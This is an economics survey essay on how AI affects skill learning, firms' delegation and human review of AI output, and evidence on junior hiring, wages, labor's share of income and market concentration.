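Experiments test individual learning more directly. Shen and Tamkin (2026), cited by Afrouzi and colleagues, randomly assigned people to use AI and found that they learned less of the skills needed for career progression. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't. In another experiment, cited by Acemoglu and colleagues, people who wrote with ChatGPT were worse at remembering their own arguments. These results support the assumption that people learn less when AI does the work, but they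 can't show whether firms ignore the loss or whether an economy could get stuck because of it.

### Why a firm would hand over judgment

A junior who never reviews contracts loses practice, but someone at the firm still decides what to do with each contract. Firms may have reasons to hand that decision to AI too.

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planners could never gather everything that people on the spot know. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, ask what happens if AI can gather it. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café in a chain. If only the manager knows what the neighborhood likes, the manager should own the café. An owner who falls out with headquarters still has a working business, so owners have more reason to learn their customers' tastes. Once AI can record that knowledge and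 pass it on, headquarters can take over and coordinate the cafés. Central ownership is better whenever

λ > 1 + 3α,

where λ is the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of extra effort, and α is the fraction of that value (before coordination) that a manager could achieve alone. If α is 0.2, central ownership wins once coordination raises the value by more than 60 percent.

Headquarters also has to be able to process what it learns. With N similar cafés, of which it can handle K, the condition becomes

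λ > (N/K)(1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

If headquarters can handle only 25 of 100 cafés, λ must exceed about 4.8 to guarantee that central ownership is better. If AI lets headquarters handle all 100, that threshold falls to 1.2.

The parties choose the arrangement that produces the most in total, so this result can occur without rival firms and involves no coordination failure. The manager still loses leverage, because what they could once withhold is now stored in a database. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect people in that position to have less bargaining power and less reason to acquire skills.

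Much of this happened before modern AI. In the 1980s, the cookie chain Mrs. Fields used software at its headquarters to tell each store when to mix dough, when to bake and when to hand out free samples. This moved decisions from store staff to people at headquarters. For AI to take over those decisions, the people at headquarters would also have to stop checking its recommendations. Local judgment still has advantages in rare situations with little data, or when a decision can't wait for a distant computer, and some laws require a human to decide.

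### The rising price of a second look

Better AI can make that checking more expensive, a problem the Wharton researchers Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, the pay needed to keep reviewers vigilant rises sharply as AI improves, because the output they check is almost always correct.

Suppose careful review costs an employee $1 of effort and catches every error, and the firm pays a bonus whenever the final result is correct. If the AI errs in 10 percent of cases, review raises the chance of earning the bonus by 10 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $10 to make review worthwhile for the employee. If the AI errs once in 1,000 cases, the bonus must be at least $1,000, and the firm would owe it on almost every case even if nobody checked. If each error costs the firm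 $10,000, a review at this lower error rate saves it $10 on average, more than the $1 of effort involved. The firm will still give up on review, because the bonus needed to motivate it is far larger than the savings.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of keeping up any human effort grows without limit as AI errors become rarer. A firm could avoid this by planting errors in 5 percent of cases and paying a little over $20 for each one caught. Reviewers would then find it worthwhile to check every case, however good the AI was. The paradox is a reason to change how firms pay for oversight, but it doesn't show that oversight must disappear.

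A related problem arises when employees can choose whether to use AI. In their main example, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, assume that success is worth 8 to the worker and 14 to the employer, while failure costs them 6 and 12. The worker succeeds 75 percent of the time. Suppose doing the task by hand costs the worker 3 in effort, of which the employer bears 0.9, and this worker is too poor at spotting errors for checking to be worthwhile.

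The worker does every task by hand if AI succeeds 53 percent of the time, but hands over every task and checks nothing if it succeeds 54 percent of the time. That one-point improvement in AI cuts the success rate from 75 percent to 54 and the employer's payoff from 6.6 to about 2.0. The employer doesn't recover the loss until AI succeeds about 72 percent of the time. Huang and colleagues show that such jumps don't depend on these particular numbers, and that workers who are good at checking can instead become more valuable.

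Both problems can occur in a firm with no competitors. They come from a conflict between the firm and its staff, which the firm can reduce through pay, training or rules about when to use AI. The loss in the second example disappears once AI is clearly more reliable than the worker, though by then the worker may be out of practice.

### What rivals add

Competition could also wear down human oversight, as Kulveit and colleagues argue. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, models a similar pressure among individual users. The benefit of delegating is

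U(n) = P(n)/C + rn,

where n is the number of people who delegate, P is the quality of their results, C is the effort involved, and r is the advantage of doing what others do. Quality eventually falls as n rises, because errors spread and people lose the ability to notice them. Careful users may still switch to delegating once most others have, because they can't keep up otherwise. Hila calls this delegation lock-in.

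Hila presents the choice between careful and careless use as a prisoner's dilemma, but the term rn makes the choices strategic complements, which is a different game that could have two equilibria. A temporary push toward checking could have a lasting effect only if there are two equilibria. Hila also assumes the payoffs instead of deriving them from costs or sales, so the model illustrates Kulveit and colleagues' claim more than it supports it.

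If customers can't tell whether a firm has checked its AI's work, competition pushes the firm to stop checking, because checking raises its costs but not its price. If customers can trace errors and make the firm pay for them, checking can be a selling point.

Rivalry can also give firms a reason to delegate negotiations. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that a negotiator who is less desperate for a deal often gets a better one, and that a firm can choose an AI agent's preferences more freely than a person's. Suppose two firms are dividing 100, and one gives its agent an unbreakable instruction to refuse anything below 60. The other does best to accept 40. If both firms give that instruction, they reach no deal and get nothing. Hadfield and Koh warn that this could become a race to the bottom. In this example, however, a firm that knows its rival has already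 committed does better not to do the same, so the race happens only if firms commit at the same time or misjudge each other.

Even a firm that wants to keep a human fallback may find it expensive. *The Institutional Window* (2026) includes a model in which people learn from the AI failures they work through and lose skill on cases they leave to AI. To keep their skill constant, they must work on a share of cases equal to

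h = γ/(φπ + γ),

where π is how often AI fails, φ is now the rate of learning from failures, and γ is the rate at which unused skill fades. If φ and γ are equal, people must work on 91 percent of cases when AI fails 10 percent of the time, and on 99 percent when it fails 1 percent of the time. In the paper's radiology example, doctors would have to read more than nine in ten scans without decisive help from AI.

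These shares depend heavily on the assumption that people learn nothing from checking correct output. If they learned half as much from checking it as from working through a failure, the required shares would be about 65 and 66 percent. That is still a lot of work to reserve for people as a precaution. A single hospital could avoid the expense by hiring radiologists who had practiced elsewhere, but if every hospital did this, there would eventually be no experienced radiologists left to hire.

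## What has AI done so far to jobs, wages and labor's share of income?

The models discussed so far predict layoffs, lower pay for people who keep their jobs, and less junior work to learn from. By late 2026, American data showed no mass layoffs. But young people were getting fewer jobs in the occupations most exposed to AI, and some studies found that pay in exposed occupations had slipped. Labor's share of income was at a record low, though much of the decline came before AI.

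Nobody can observe the same economy without AI, so each estimate depends on a comparison. Most of the studies measure the change in one group after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and subtract the change in another group over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences. Their results differ partly because they compare different groups.

### Fewer first jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the best-known evidence, using ADP payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million full-time American workers a month. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do or speed up. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed groups is therefore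 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89 instead of 110 for every 100 employed in 2022).

The first version of the paper, in August 2025, reported a relative decline of 13 percent. That figure came from a regression that adjusted for changes at each firm, so it isn't comparable with the new one. On the new measure, the shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025, so it has grown by about 4 percentage points in a year.

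Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent across all ages, and by 4 percent in the most exposed group of occupations. Firms are hiring fewer young workers but aren't losing or dismissing them at a higher rate. This is what one might expect if AI were taking over the junior tasks in Afrouzi and colleagues' model, but a hiring slowdown alone doesn't show that an economy is heading for the model's low-learning state.

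Anthropic classifies conversations with its Claude models by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the AI. Young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where users tend to hand tasks over. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where they more often work with the AI, especially among workers over 40. High interest rates or remote work wouldn't obviously explain this pattern.

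Education may explain a good part of the gap, however. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and controlling for this halves the estimated gap between the most and least exposed groups, from 18 percentage points to 9. The smaller figure is better if young graduates are struggling because the pandemic disrupted their education. But if they are struggling because AI is good at exactly the things colleges teach, the control removes part of AI's effect. Exposed occupations also boomed during the pandemic. They have lost about 30 points relative to the least exposed group since their peak in 2020, but about 13 of those points only reversed the boom.

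The gap is also much smaller in the American Community Survey, a national survey by the Census Bureau. The table shows employment growth at ages 22 to 25 between 2022 and 2024 in the most exposed group of occupations, minus growth in the least exposed group, in percentage points:

| | ADP payrolls | Census survey |
|---|---|---|
| All industries | −13.2 | −2.2 |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 | −21.3 |
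| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 |

The survey's overall gap is too small to distinguish from zero. The Census Bureau's 2024 change to its population weights explains part of the discrepancy, but even without weights the survey's gap widens only to 4.7 points. ADP's sample also leans toward larger firms, so it could miss young people who found work at small new ones. Both sources show the decline in business services, so it looks real, but a 19 percent shortfall across the whole economy looks unlikely.

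### Studies that find little or no effect

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) uses Danish data that, unlike ADP's records, identify who uses AI. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers and office clerks, and linked the answers to government records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, the earnings and hours of chatbot users had changed no differently from those of comparable non-users. The estimates rule out average effects larger than 2 percent, and they hold even for daily users. Among users, 85 percent said they spent the time they saved on other work tasks, which helps explain why their hours didn't fall.

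Early-career employment in occupations exposed to AI has declined in Denmark too, but it didn't fall any more at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots than at other workplaces.

Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports that in 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale University measured how the mix of occupations across the American labor market had changed in the 33 months since ChatGPT's release. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the occupations most at risk should have shrunk, but the Lab found that the mix was broadly stable. Its analysis of October 14, 2026 still found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*. The occupational mix is a crude measure, though, because it wouldn't change if firms hired a 40-year-old accountant instead of a 23-year-old one, or if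 they cut every accountant's pay.

*Labor, Despite AI* (Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues, 2026) links firms' own reports of AI use to their employees' tax records. It compares coworkers at American firms that adopted AI in 2021 or 2022. After adoption, pay grew 2 to 3 percent more for workers in the most exposed tenth of occupations than for their colleagues, and layoffs were no more common among them. Exposed workers at shrinking firms did worse. Their pay growth relative to their colleagues' was about 6 to 7 percentage points lower than at other firms.

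Most of these firms adopted AI before ChatGPT existed, so the results provide little evidence about chatbots. Chequer and colleagues are preparing a similar analysis of firms that had adopted chatbots by 2024.

### Why they can all be right

Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and in 2022 a little over half of them worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations. Even if AI caused the entire 19 percent shortfall, it would be only about 1 percent of all jobs in the sample. A shortfall that small could easily fail to show up in a measure that covers workers of every age.

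Estimates of AI's effect on jobs depend on which groups are compared. Suppose every accounting firm in a city expects AI to take over junior work and hires 10 percent fewer graduates, including the firms that haven't adopted AI yet. Humlum and Vestergaard compare adopters with non-adopters, which would show no effect here. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations, and comparing accountants with electricians would show a 10 percent drop. But both results would also appear if AI had no effect and higher interest rates had hurt accounting firms but not electricians. Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study therefore shows that firms using chatbots didn't cut junior jobs more than other firms, which weakens the case that AI has reduced junior jobs but doesn't settle it.

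A comparison between firms would also miss much of the harm in the layoff trap. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, one firm's layoffs reduce sales equally at every firm in the sector, whether or not the others have automated, so comparing adopters with non-adopters cancels out the loss. Measuring this demand externality would require comparing whole cities or industries with different amounts of automation.

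The groups in the Danish study also overlap. At workplaces that neither encouraged chatbots nor provided tools or training, about 40 percent of workers had used one at work anyway. But only 7 percent used one daily, compared with 28 percent at workplaces that did all three. The Danish records also stop in December 2024, while the American payroll data run through June 2026, and AI improved a great deal in between.

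### Unemployment, payrolls and announced layoffs

American unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, low by historical standards, but payrolls fell by 6,000 that month, as HRD America reported in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Low unemployment can coexist with weak hiring if few people leave their jobs. In the ADP data, both hiring and departures have fallen at every age since 2022. This suits people who like their jobs but makes it hard to find a first job or a better one.

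Goldman Sachs has counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers typically lay off more than 1.5 million people a month. Goldman also estimates that data centers have pushed construction employment 319,000 jobs above its trend.

Employers' stated reasons for layoffs are weak evidence. TechEquity's *AI & Jobs*, an advocacy group's review of 28 studies, argues that companies have blamed AI for layoffs that corrected pandemic over-hiring or were meant to impress investors. Other companies may keep quiet about AI to avoid upsetting their staff or customers. The count could therefore be too high or too low.

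Even if managers were honest, a count of announced AI layoffs would leave out many of the jobs lost to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find the decline in reduced hiring, and a job that a firm never advertises doesn't count as a layoff. The count would also leave out jobs lost through a demand externality. If a restaurant lays off waiters because AI has replaced the office workers who used to eat there, its owner will blame a lack of customers.

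### Lower pay in the same jobs

If AI mainly improves employers' outside options, pay should fall while people keep their jobs. Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, find this pattern in American industries that rely on knowledge work, such as finance and professional services. They compare occupations within the same industry before and after ChatGPT's release. By 2025, median pay in an occupation at the 90th percentile of AI exposure had fallen by 4.9 percent relative to one at the 10th percentile. They detected no change in employment.

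The same pay gap was 6.7 percent in 2024, so it didn't widen in 2025 even though AI use spread. Effects are larger in more recent data from job postings and online career profiles, with advertised pay down by 8.7 percent and starting pay by 10.8 percent by mid-2026. Losses were largest in junior positions, including those held by people over 40, and weren't significant in senior positions. Acemoglu and Restrepo, by contrast, found that earlier automation hit relatively well-paid workers within each group.

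Azar and colleagues also provide some of the most direct evidence on workers' outside options. Among highly exposed workers, direct moves between jobs fell by 2.8 percentage points a year relative to barely exposed workers, more than a quarter of the earlier rate. Highly exposed workers were no more likely to drop out of work for a long time. Their decisions to leave a job also became less sensitive to pay, which makes it easier for firms to pay less without losing staff.

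The separation elasticity η measures this sensitivity. The study's average is −2.27, meaning that a firm that pays 1 percent more loses about 2.3 percent fewer workers. In a standard benchmark model, the value of what a worker adds to output exceeds the wage by a proportion of

1/(2|η|),

which here is 22 percent. A worker who adds 100 would earn 82. If η weakened to −1.8, to take an invented figure, the proportion would be 28 percent and the same worker would earn 78. Azar and colleagues treat this formula only as a rough indicator, because it can fail when, for example, workers bargain over pay.

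These results fit the Nash bargaining example, but a slump in office hiring for some other reason would also make workers less likely to move and easier to underpay. The study uses its career-profile data to compare occupations within the same firm, which rules out many such reasons but not all. It also measures only which occupations AI could affect and doesn't observe which firms use it.

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study from the investment firm Apollo, uses data on actual Claude usage instead. Across 321 occupations, it reports that real wage growth fell 6.7 percent after 2023 where usage was high, with no detectable change in employment. It puts the total loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. That would be 6.7 percent of a $72,000 salary, so the percentage seems to describe how much lower pay ended up rather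 than how much more slowly it grew.

The study's estimated loss for service workers is 24.3 percent, which is hard to believe as an effect of chatbots over a couple of years, so its results call for caution. The study adjusts for lasting differences between occupations and for nationwide changes in each year, but something else may have affected pay in those particular jobs.

However, Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI*, cites a survey in which workers who embraced AI earned about $81,500 on average and those who resisted it earned about $65,600. This gap probably exists because managers and other well-paid people are more likely to take up AI.

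The ADP records only partly match the wage findings. Among people who stayed at the same firm, base pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs. But starting pay showed no clear relationship with exposure for young recruits and rose slightly faster in exposed jobs for older recruits, whereas Azar and colleagues find large falls in starting pay. Their starting wages are partly estimated from postings, salary websites and visa applications, while ADP records what firms actually pay. Estimation can't fully explain the discrepancy, because advertised wages fell as well. ADP's figures also leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly exposed, well-paid occupations.

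AI may also improve some workers' outside options by helping them do better-paid jobs. In Denmark, chatbot users were more likely than non-users to change occupation, and the users who did saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than other employed workers' earnings. These users were too few to raise average earnings, and chatbots may not have caused their moves, since ambitious people may be more likely both to try chatbots and to change careers.

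### A record-low labor share

Labor's share of American income fell to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the government's series began in 1947, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*. Corporate profit margins reached a record at the same time. Definitions of the labor share differ, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 60 percent that Kulveit and colleagues cite.

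Much of the decline in labor's share of income happened more than a decade before ChatGPT. In 2011, economists at the Bureau of Labor Statistics put the share at about 64 percent on average between 1947 and 2000, and at about 58 percent in late 2010. The Bureau has revised its data since then, but on those figures more than half of the fall to 52.8 percent had happened by late 2010.

Gregory Daco, an economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, also thinks that the productivity gains behind the latest record largely predate the AI boom. Roytburg's article attributes them to a decade of ordinary automation, cost-cutting and investment, though AI may still have contributed since 2022. Daco warns that labor's share could fall below 50 percent if the gains keep going to capital and a few firms.

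Wages can rise even as labor's share of income falls. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) prove that, in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, the labor share that gives workers the highest wage depends only on capital per worker. If labor's share is above that level, more automation raises wages while lowering the share.

A textbook production function shows how this can happen. If each worker has k units of capital and labor's share is s, output per worker is k^(1−s) and the wage is

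w = s·k^(1−s).

A lower s gives workers a smaller slice, but if k is above 1 it also makes output larger. If k is large enough, the wage is highest at s = 1/ln k. With 8 units of capital per worker, that is about 48 percent:

| Labor's share | Output | Wage | Owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 50% | 123 | 103 | 154 |
| 40% | 152 | 101 | 227 |
| 30% | 187 | 93 | 327 |

Autor and Kausik estimate that labor's share is above the level that would maximize wages in the United States and all 11 other industrialized countries they examine. They attribute 16 percent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the fall in labor's share.

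This result usefully corrects the idea that workers must lose whenever their share falls, but it assumes competitive markets, so it leaves out both the rents that workers can lose and employers' power to hold down pay. It also describes what tends to happen over decades, whereas Daco estimates that in the second quarter of 2026 pay was flat or slightly down after inflation while output grew. In the example, even the change that helps workers most gives them 3 percent more and owners 54 percent more. Autor and Kausik expect such shifts to cause serious social and political problems.

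### Leverage behind the figures

An unemployment rate of 4 percent means employers still need most of the people who want to work. If those people all stopped working at once, production would collapse, so workers as a group still have a great deal of leverage. But the rate doesn't measure how much one worker could gain by threatening to leave. As the bargaining example showed, that gain can shrink while employment stays high.

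The decline in junior hiring more clearly hurts people who have not yet started a career than those already in one. Experienced workers might even gain leverage for a while if fewer juniors are learning to do their jobs.

Wages are hard to interpret because they reflect both what workers produce and how much employers depend on them. In Caballero's high-capital state, workers earned more even though AI did half the work. A pay cut could reflect a weaker bargaining position or less valuable work.

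The labor share is pay as a share of output, and it can fall without anyone's bargaining position getting worse. There is no bargaining in the table above. Like the profit totals in most models, the labor share also doesn't show who owns the capital.

Job-to-job moves come closest to measuring a worker's outside option, because each one shows that a worker had another job available. The rate of these moves is low now, partly because hiring is weak almost everywhere. If hiring recovers and workers in occupations exposed to AI still change jobs less often than they used to, weak hiring will no longer be a good explanation.

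## Do the conditions for a coordination failure hold in real markets?

Several of the models predict similar job and wage figures, so those figures can't show which model describes real markets. The models' assumptions are easier to tell apart. Experiments suggest that firms plan to invest more in AI when they learn how many of their rivals already have. There is much less evidence that AI layoffs reduce other firms' sales, although both the layoff trap and Banerjee and Wang's model depend on this effect.

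### Do firms adopt AI because their rivals do?

If most travel agencies in a country start using AI in the same year, there are at least three possible reasons. AI may have become cheap enough that each agency would have bought it anyway, which economists call a common shock. Some agencies may be imitating others because they assume the others know what they are doing. Or AI may be worth more to an agency once its rivals have it, because the agency would otherwise lose customers to them. Only the last reason makes the agencies' choices strategic complements, but adoption figures look the same in all three cases.

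Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025), in *The Innovation Race*, ruled out common shocks with an experiment inside a Bank of Italy survey of about 3,000 firms. They asked each firm what share of its competitors used AI or robots, told a random half the true figure, and then asked every firm about its own plans. A common shock would affect both halves equally, so it can't explain a difference between them.

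On average, firms had guessed about 25 percentage points too low. A firm became 0.7 percentage points more likely to plan to adopt robots for each percentage point increase in the share of competitors it expected to adopt these technologies. The experiment found no significant effect on plans for AI, but it couldn't rule out a modest one.

*Innovation without borders*, by Baumann, Cullen and colleagues, reports a similar experiment from late 2025 with 3,316 firms in twelve euro-area countries. This time, the information did affect firms' plans for AI investment. Firms that received the true figures planned to devote 10.1 percent of their investment to AI over the next year, compared with 8.3 percent for the other firms. For each percentage point increase in the share of domestic competitors that a firm expected to invest in AI, the firm raised the AI share of its own investment by 0.57 points.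 Beliefs about foreign competitors had no significant effect.

Competition is harder to separate from imitation. A monopolist could still learn from other firms that AI is useful, but it wouldn't worry about falling behind, so competition should matter more in less concentrated markets. Baumann and colleagues find a stronger response where the domestic market is less concentrated. In Italy, however, the response for robots was, if anything, stronger in more concentrated markets, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Both motives probably play a part.

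Even if the whole response came from competition, it might be too weak to produce two equilibria. Cooper and John's test requires a firm's best choice to rise at least one for one with everyone else's, and the Italian estimate for robots is 0.7. Taken literally, that estimate means that if some event leads an extra 1 percent of firms to adopt robots, the total increase will be about 3.4 percent of firms once they have all reacted to one another (1/(1 − 0.704) ≈ 3.4). There would still be only one equilibrium unless firms respond more strongly at some other level of adoption. The test doesn't apply directly to the European estimate of 0.57, because that estimate relates a share of a firm's budget to a share of its competitors.

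Both experiments measured plans, and firms may use the AI they buy to assist their staff rather than replace them. Firms in Banerjee and Wang's city also have a different reason to automate from firms that invest to keep up with a competitor. They automate because other firms' layoffs have left them with too few customers, and neither experiment tested whether this happens.

In theory, rivals' adoption can also discourage a firm from adopting AI. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, point out that wages fall as rivals replace workers, so a firm that still employs people saves less by replacing them. The experiments couldn't have detected this effect, because telling a manager about competitors doesn't change wages.

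Company announcements are weaker evidence of a race. *Caught up in the AI rat race* finds that pressure from peers leads firms to overstate their AI investment. In the call-center industry, TP aims to save €150 to 170 million a year through AI and cost-cutting, and the chief executive of TaskUs has said AI agents could cut customer support costs by 25 to 50 percent, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*. Both companies might make the same statements if they were racing each other, if AI had become cheap, or if they wanted to impress investors.

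### Replacing staff or helping them

In Baumann and colleagues' survey, 62 percent of firms used AI very infrequently or not at all, and only 9 percent used it significantly.

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use Anthropic's Claude models. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that automation, in which users hand a task over to Claude, made up 77 percent of business uses when companies connected Claude to their own software, compared with about 50 percent of uses on its website. In the January 2026 edition, augmentation, in which users work on a task with Claude, made up 52 percent of website use, down from 57 percent a year earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026).

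For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) compared its chat products with Claude Code, a tool in which the AI can work alone for long stretches. People typically go through 13 exchanges to produce a blog post or article in chat, but write only one prompt in Claude Code. For most kinds of output, Claude has more freedom to make decisions in Claude Code. About two-thirds of the average difference arises because people delegate more there when doing the same tasks. The growth of such tools could therefore increase AI delegation even if people kept doing the same work.

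But "automation" in these reports means that the user gives little input, whereas in the economic models it means that the firm does without a worker. Either can happen without the other. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) describes a company that decided it could do without junior analysts because its executives could now query databases with AI's help. The executives may exchange many messages with the AI, which would count as augmentation, yet the company employs fewer people. Another company might hand whole tasks to AI and keep all its staff.

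That example comes from Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), a study based on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, but only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. In most cases, the company planned to expand with its existing staff. In about a third, it didn't replace people who had resigned. One company cut its planned hiring of document reviewers by more than 90 percent.

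Anthropic interviewed its own customers, so the shares may not hold for other companies. Still, the interviews are consistent with the payroll data. In that data, young people's employment fell mainly through reduced hiring, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the decline was mostly in occupations where AI automates work.

They fit the layoff trap less well. In its baseline, firms produce the same amount with fewer people. But Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), a Chinese article about the study, reports that among the uses of AI with a clear benefit in the interviews, 55 percent raised output, only 19 percent cut costs, and only 7 percent benefited employees directly. A company that grows without hiring also doesn't take away anyone's current wage. It reduces other firms' sales only relative to what they would have been if it had hired, so the loss is harder to notice and measure.

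### Do layoffs cost other firms sales?

Studies of local job multipliers provide the closest evidence. The economist Enrico Moretti estimated in 2010 that each additional manufacturing job in an American city supports about 1.6 jobs in local services such as shops and restaurants. Spending does spread from one employer's workers to other businesses. Banerjee and Wang use such estimates to set the strength of the feedback in their model.

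However, a multiplier for new factories may overstate the effect of automating an office. A new factory brings a city both wages and orders for local suppliers. A law firm that replaces some staff with AI stops paying their wages but still rents its office and hires local cleaners. Ideally, a study would follow the sales of shops and service firms in places where AI had replaced many workers and compare them with sales in similar places where it hadn't.

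The effect also depends on what happens to the money firms save. Both baselines assume that owners spend none of it in the affected market.

That assumption could be more realistic for a country that imports its AI. Athey and Scott Morton model such a country, where the fees firms pay for AI go abroad. If the supplier charges enough, the country can end up poorer even though AI makes its firms more productive. No firm takes into account that its payments to the supplier leave the economy, or that its layoffs lower other workers' wages. The model fits a country without its own AI industry much better than it fits the United States, where much of AI companies' income stays in the country.

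Call centers in middle-income countries may come closest to Banerjee and Wang's city. The workers spend their wages locally, while many of the companies that save money by automating customer service are based elsewhere. If the jobs disappear, local shops lose customers and gain little from the extra profits.

### Do displaced workers recover their income?

Call centers are also one of the few industries with recent evidence on where workers go next. Revelio Labs reported in October 2026 that worldwide call center employment was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Of the 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight were lower than a year earlier. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots.

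Of the call center workers in middle-income countries who change jobs, only about 11 percent move up into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay is 7 to 13 percent higher. Half go into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. The figures don't show how long people were out of work, how much less they earned, or whether they had lost their jobs or quit.

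AI may also move some of this work between countries. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune that companies can trade labor across borders more easily when AI helps with language. An earlier translation tool on eBay raised international exports by 17.5 percent. A call center in a rich country could lose jobs to a country with lower wages as well as to AI, and some of the lost wages would then go to workers abroad.

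Older research on job loss gives a better idea of how much income people recover. In a 1993 study of Pennsylvania workers, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan found that long-serving employees who left struggling firms had lasting earnings losses of about 25 percent. That is a severe hardship for most families, but these workers eventually recovered about three-quarters of their income, so they lost much less than the models require.

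In the layoff trap example, displaced workers recovered 30 percent of their pay, and ten competing firms automated 31.5 percentage points more of their tasks than was best for their joint profits. If workers recovered 75 percent, the excess would shrink to about 11 points. That recovery would also rule out the automated state in Banerjee and Wang's worked example, where the threshold is 52 percent, provided the new jobs were local.

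These comparisons could be too reassuring. Losses are larger soon after a layoff than years later, and the models depend on how much people spend in the meantime. If AI took over many occupations at once, displaced workers would also have fewer similar jobs to move into than the Pennsylvanians did.

### Are markets becoming more concentrated?

Market concentration weakens the layoff trap because a firm with few rivals bears more of the harm it causes. But the trap's severity levels off quickly as the number of firms grows. With five firms, the gap between competitive and jointly optimal automation is already 80 percent of its maximum. AI would have to turn a market into a near-monopoly, or break up an existing one, to change that gap much.

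*Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026) measures AI adoption in American industries by job advertisements that ask for AI skills. Between 2010 and 2018, industries where this measure grew faster also became more concentrated. An increase of one standard deviation was associated with a gain of about 8 percentage points in the largest firm's share of sales. Between 2019 and 2025, the association nearly disappeared.

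They explain this with a model in which adopting AI has a fixed cost, so large firms adopt it first. As AI gets cheaper, these firms use more of it and take customers from smaller rivals. Eventually it becomes cheap enough for smaller firms to adopt too, and they win some of those customers back. In the model, concentration peaks when about 15 percent of firms use AI. About 18 percent of American businesses used it between November 2025 and January 2026, so Firooz and colleagues expect further adoption to reduce concentration.

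That prediction is shaky. The model's estimate of adoption from American data is 15.2 percent, almost exactly at the peak, so a small error could mean the economy is on the other side. The data cover fewer than 90 industries and only publicly listed companies, and the correlations don't prove that AI caused the changes.

Firms can also gain market power without their industry becoming more concentrated. In both periods, industries that adopted more AI raised their markups (the margin between price and cost). In the model, this happens when AI itself gets cheaper, because firms that use it don't pass on all of their savings. Customers would then gain less from automation than they do in the layoff trap's baseline, where prices fall.

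Concentration among AI suppliers could hurt workers too. Athey and Scott Morton show theoretically that a supplier with few competitors could cause a "double harm". Cheap AI first displaces workers and lowers their wages. The supplier can then raise its price almost to the point where firms would rehire people, so the jobs don't come back and the same workers pay more for what the firms sell.

### Tasks that depend on one another

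In the layoff trap model, firms automate tasks one at a time, starting with the easiest, and automating one task doesn't affect the value of doing another well. In real jobs, the value of one task often depends on how well another is done. For example, a brilliant legal argument is worth little if the lawyer misses the filing deadline.

In *O-Ring Automation* (2026), Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb assume that the qualities of a job's tasks multiply together, so one task done badly spoils the whole product. Economists call this O-ring production, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, when AI takes over some tasks, the worker has more time for the rest and does them better.

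Suppose a consultant drafts reports and deals with clients, and the output is worth 100 times the quality of the drafting times the quality of the client work. A consultant who does both reaches a quality of 0.7 on each, and one who only deals with clients reaches 0.9. The numbers are invented for illustration:

| | Output with the consultant | Output with AI alone | What the consultant adds |
|---|---|---|---|
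| No AI | 49 | 0 | 49 |
| AI drafts at 0.6 and handles clients at 0.3 | 54 | 18 | 36 |
| AI drafts at 0.95 and handles clients at 0.3 | 86 | 29 | 57 |
| AI does both at 0.95 | 86 | 90 | Nothing |

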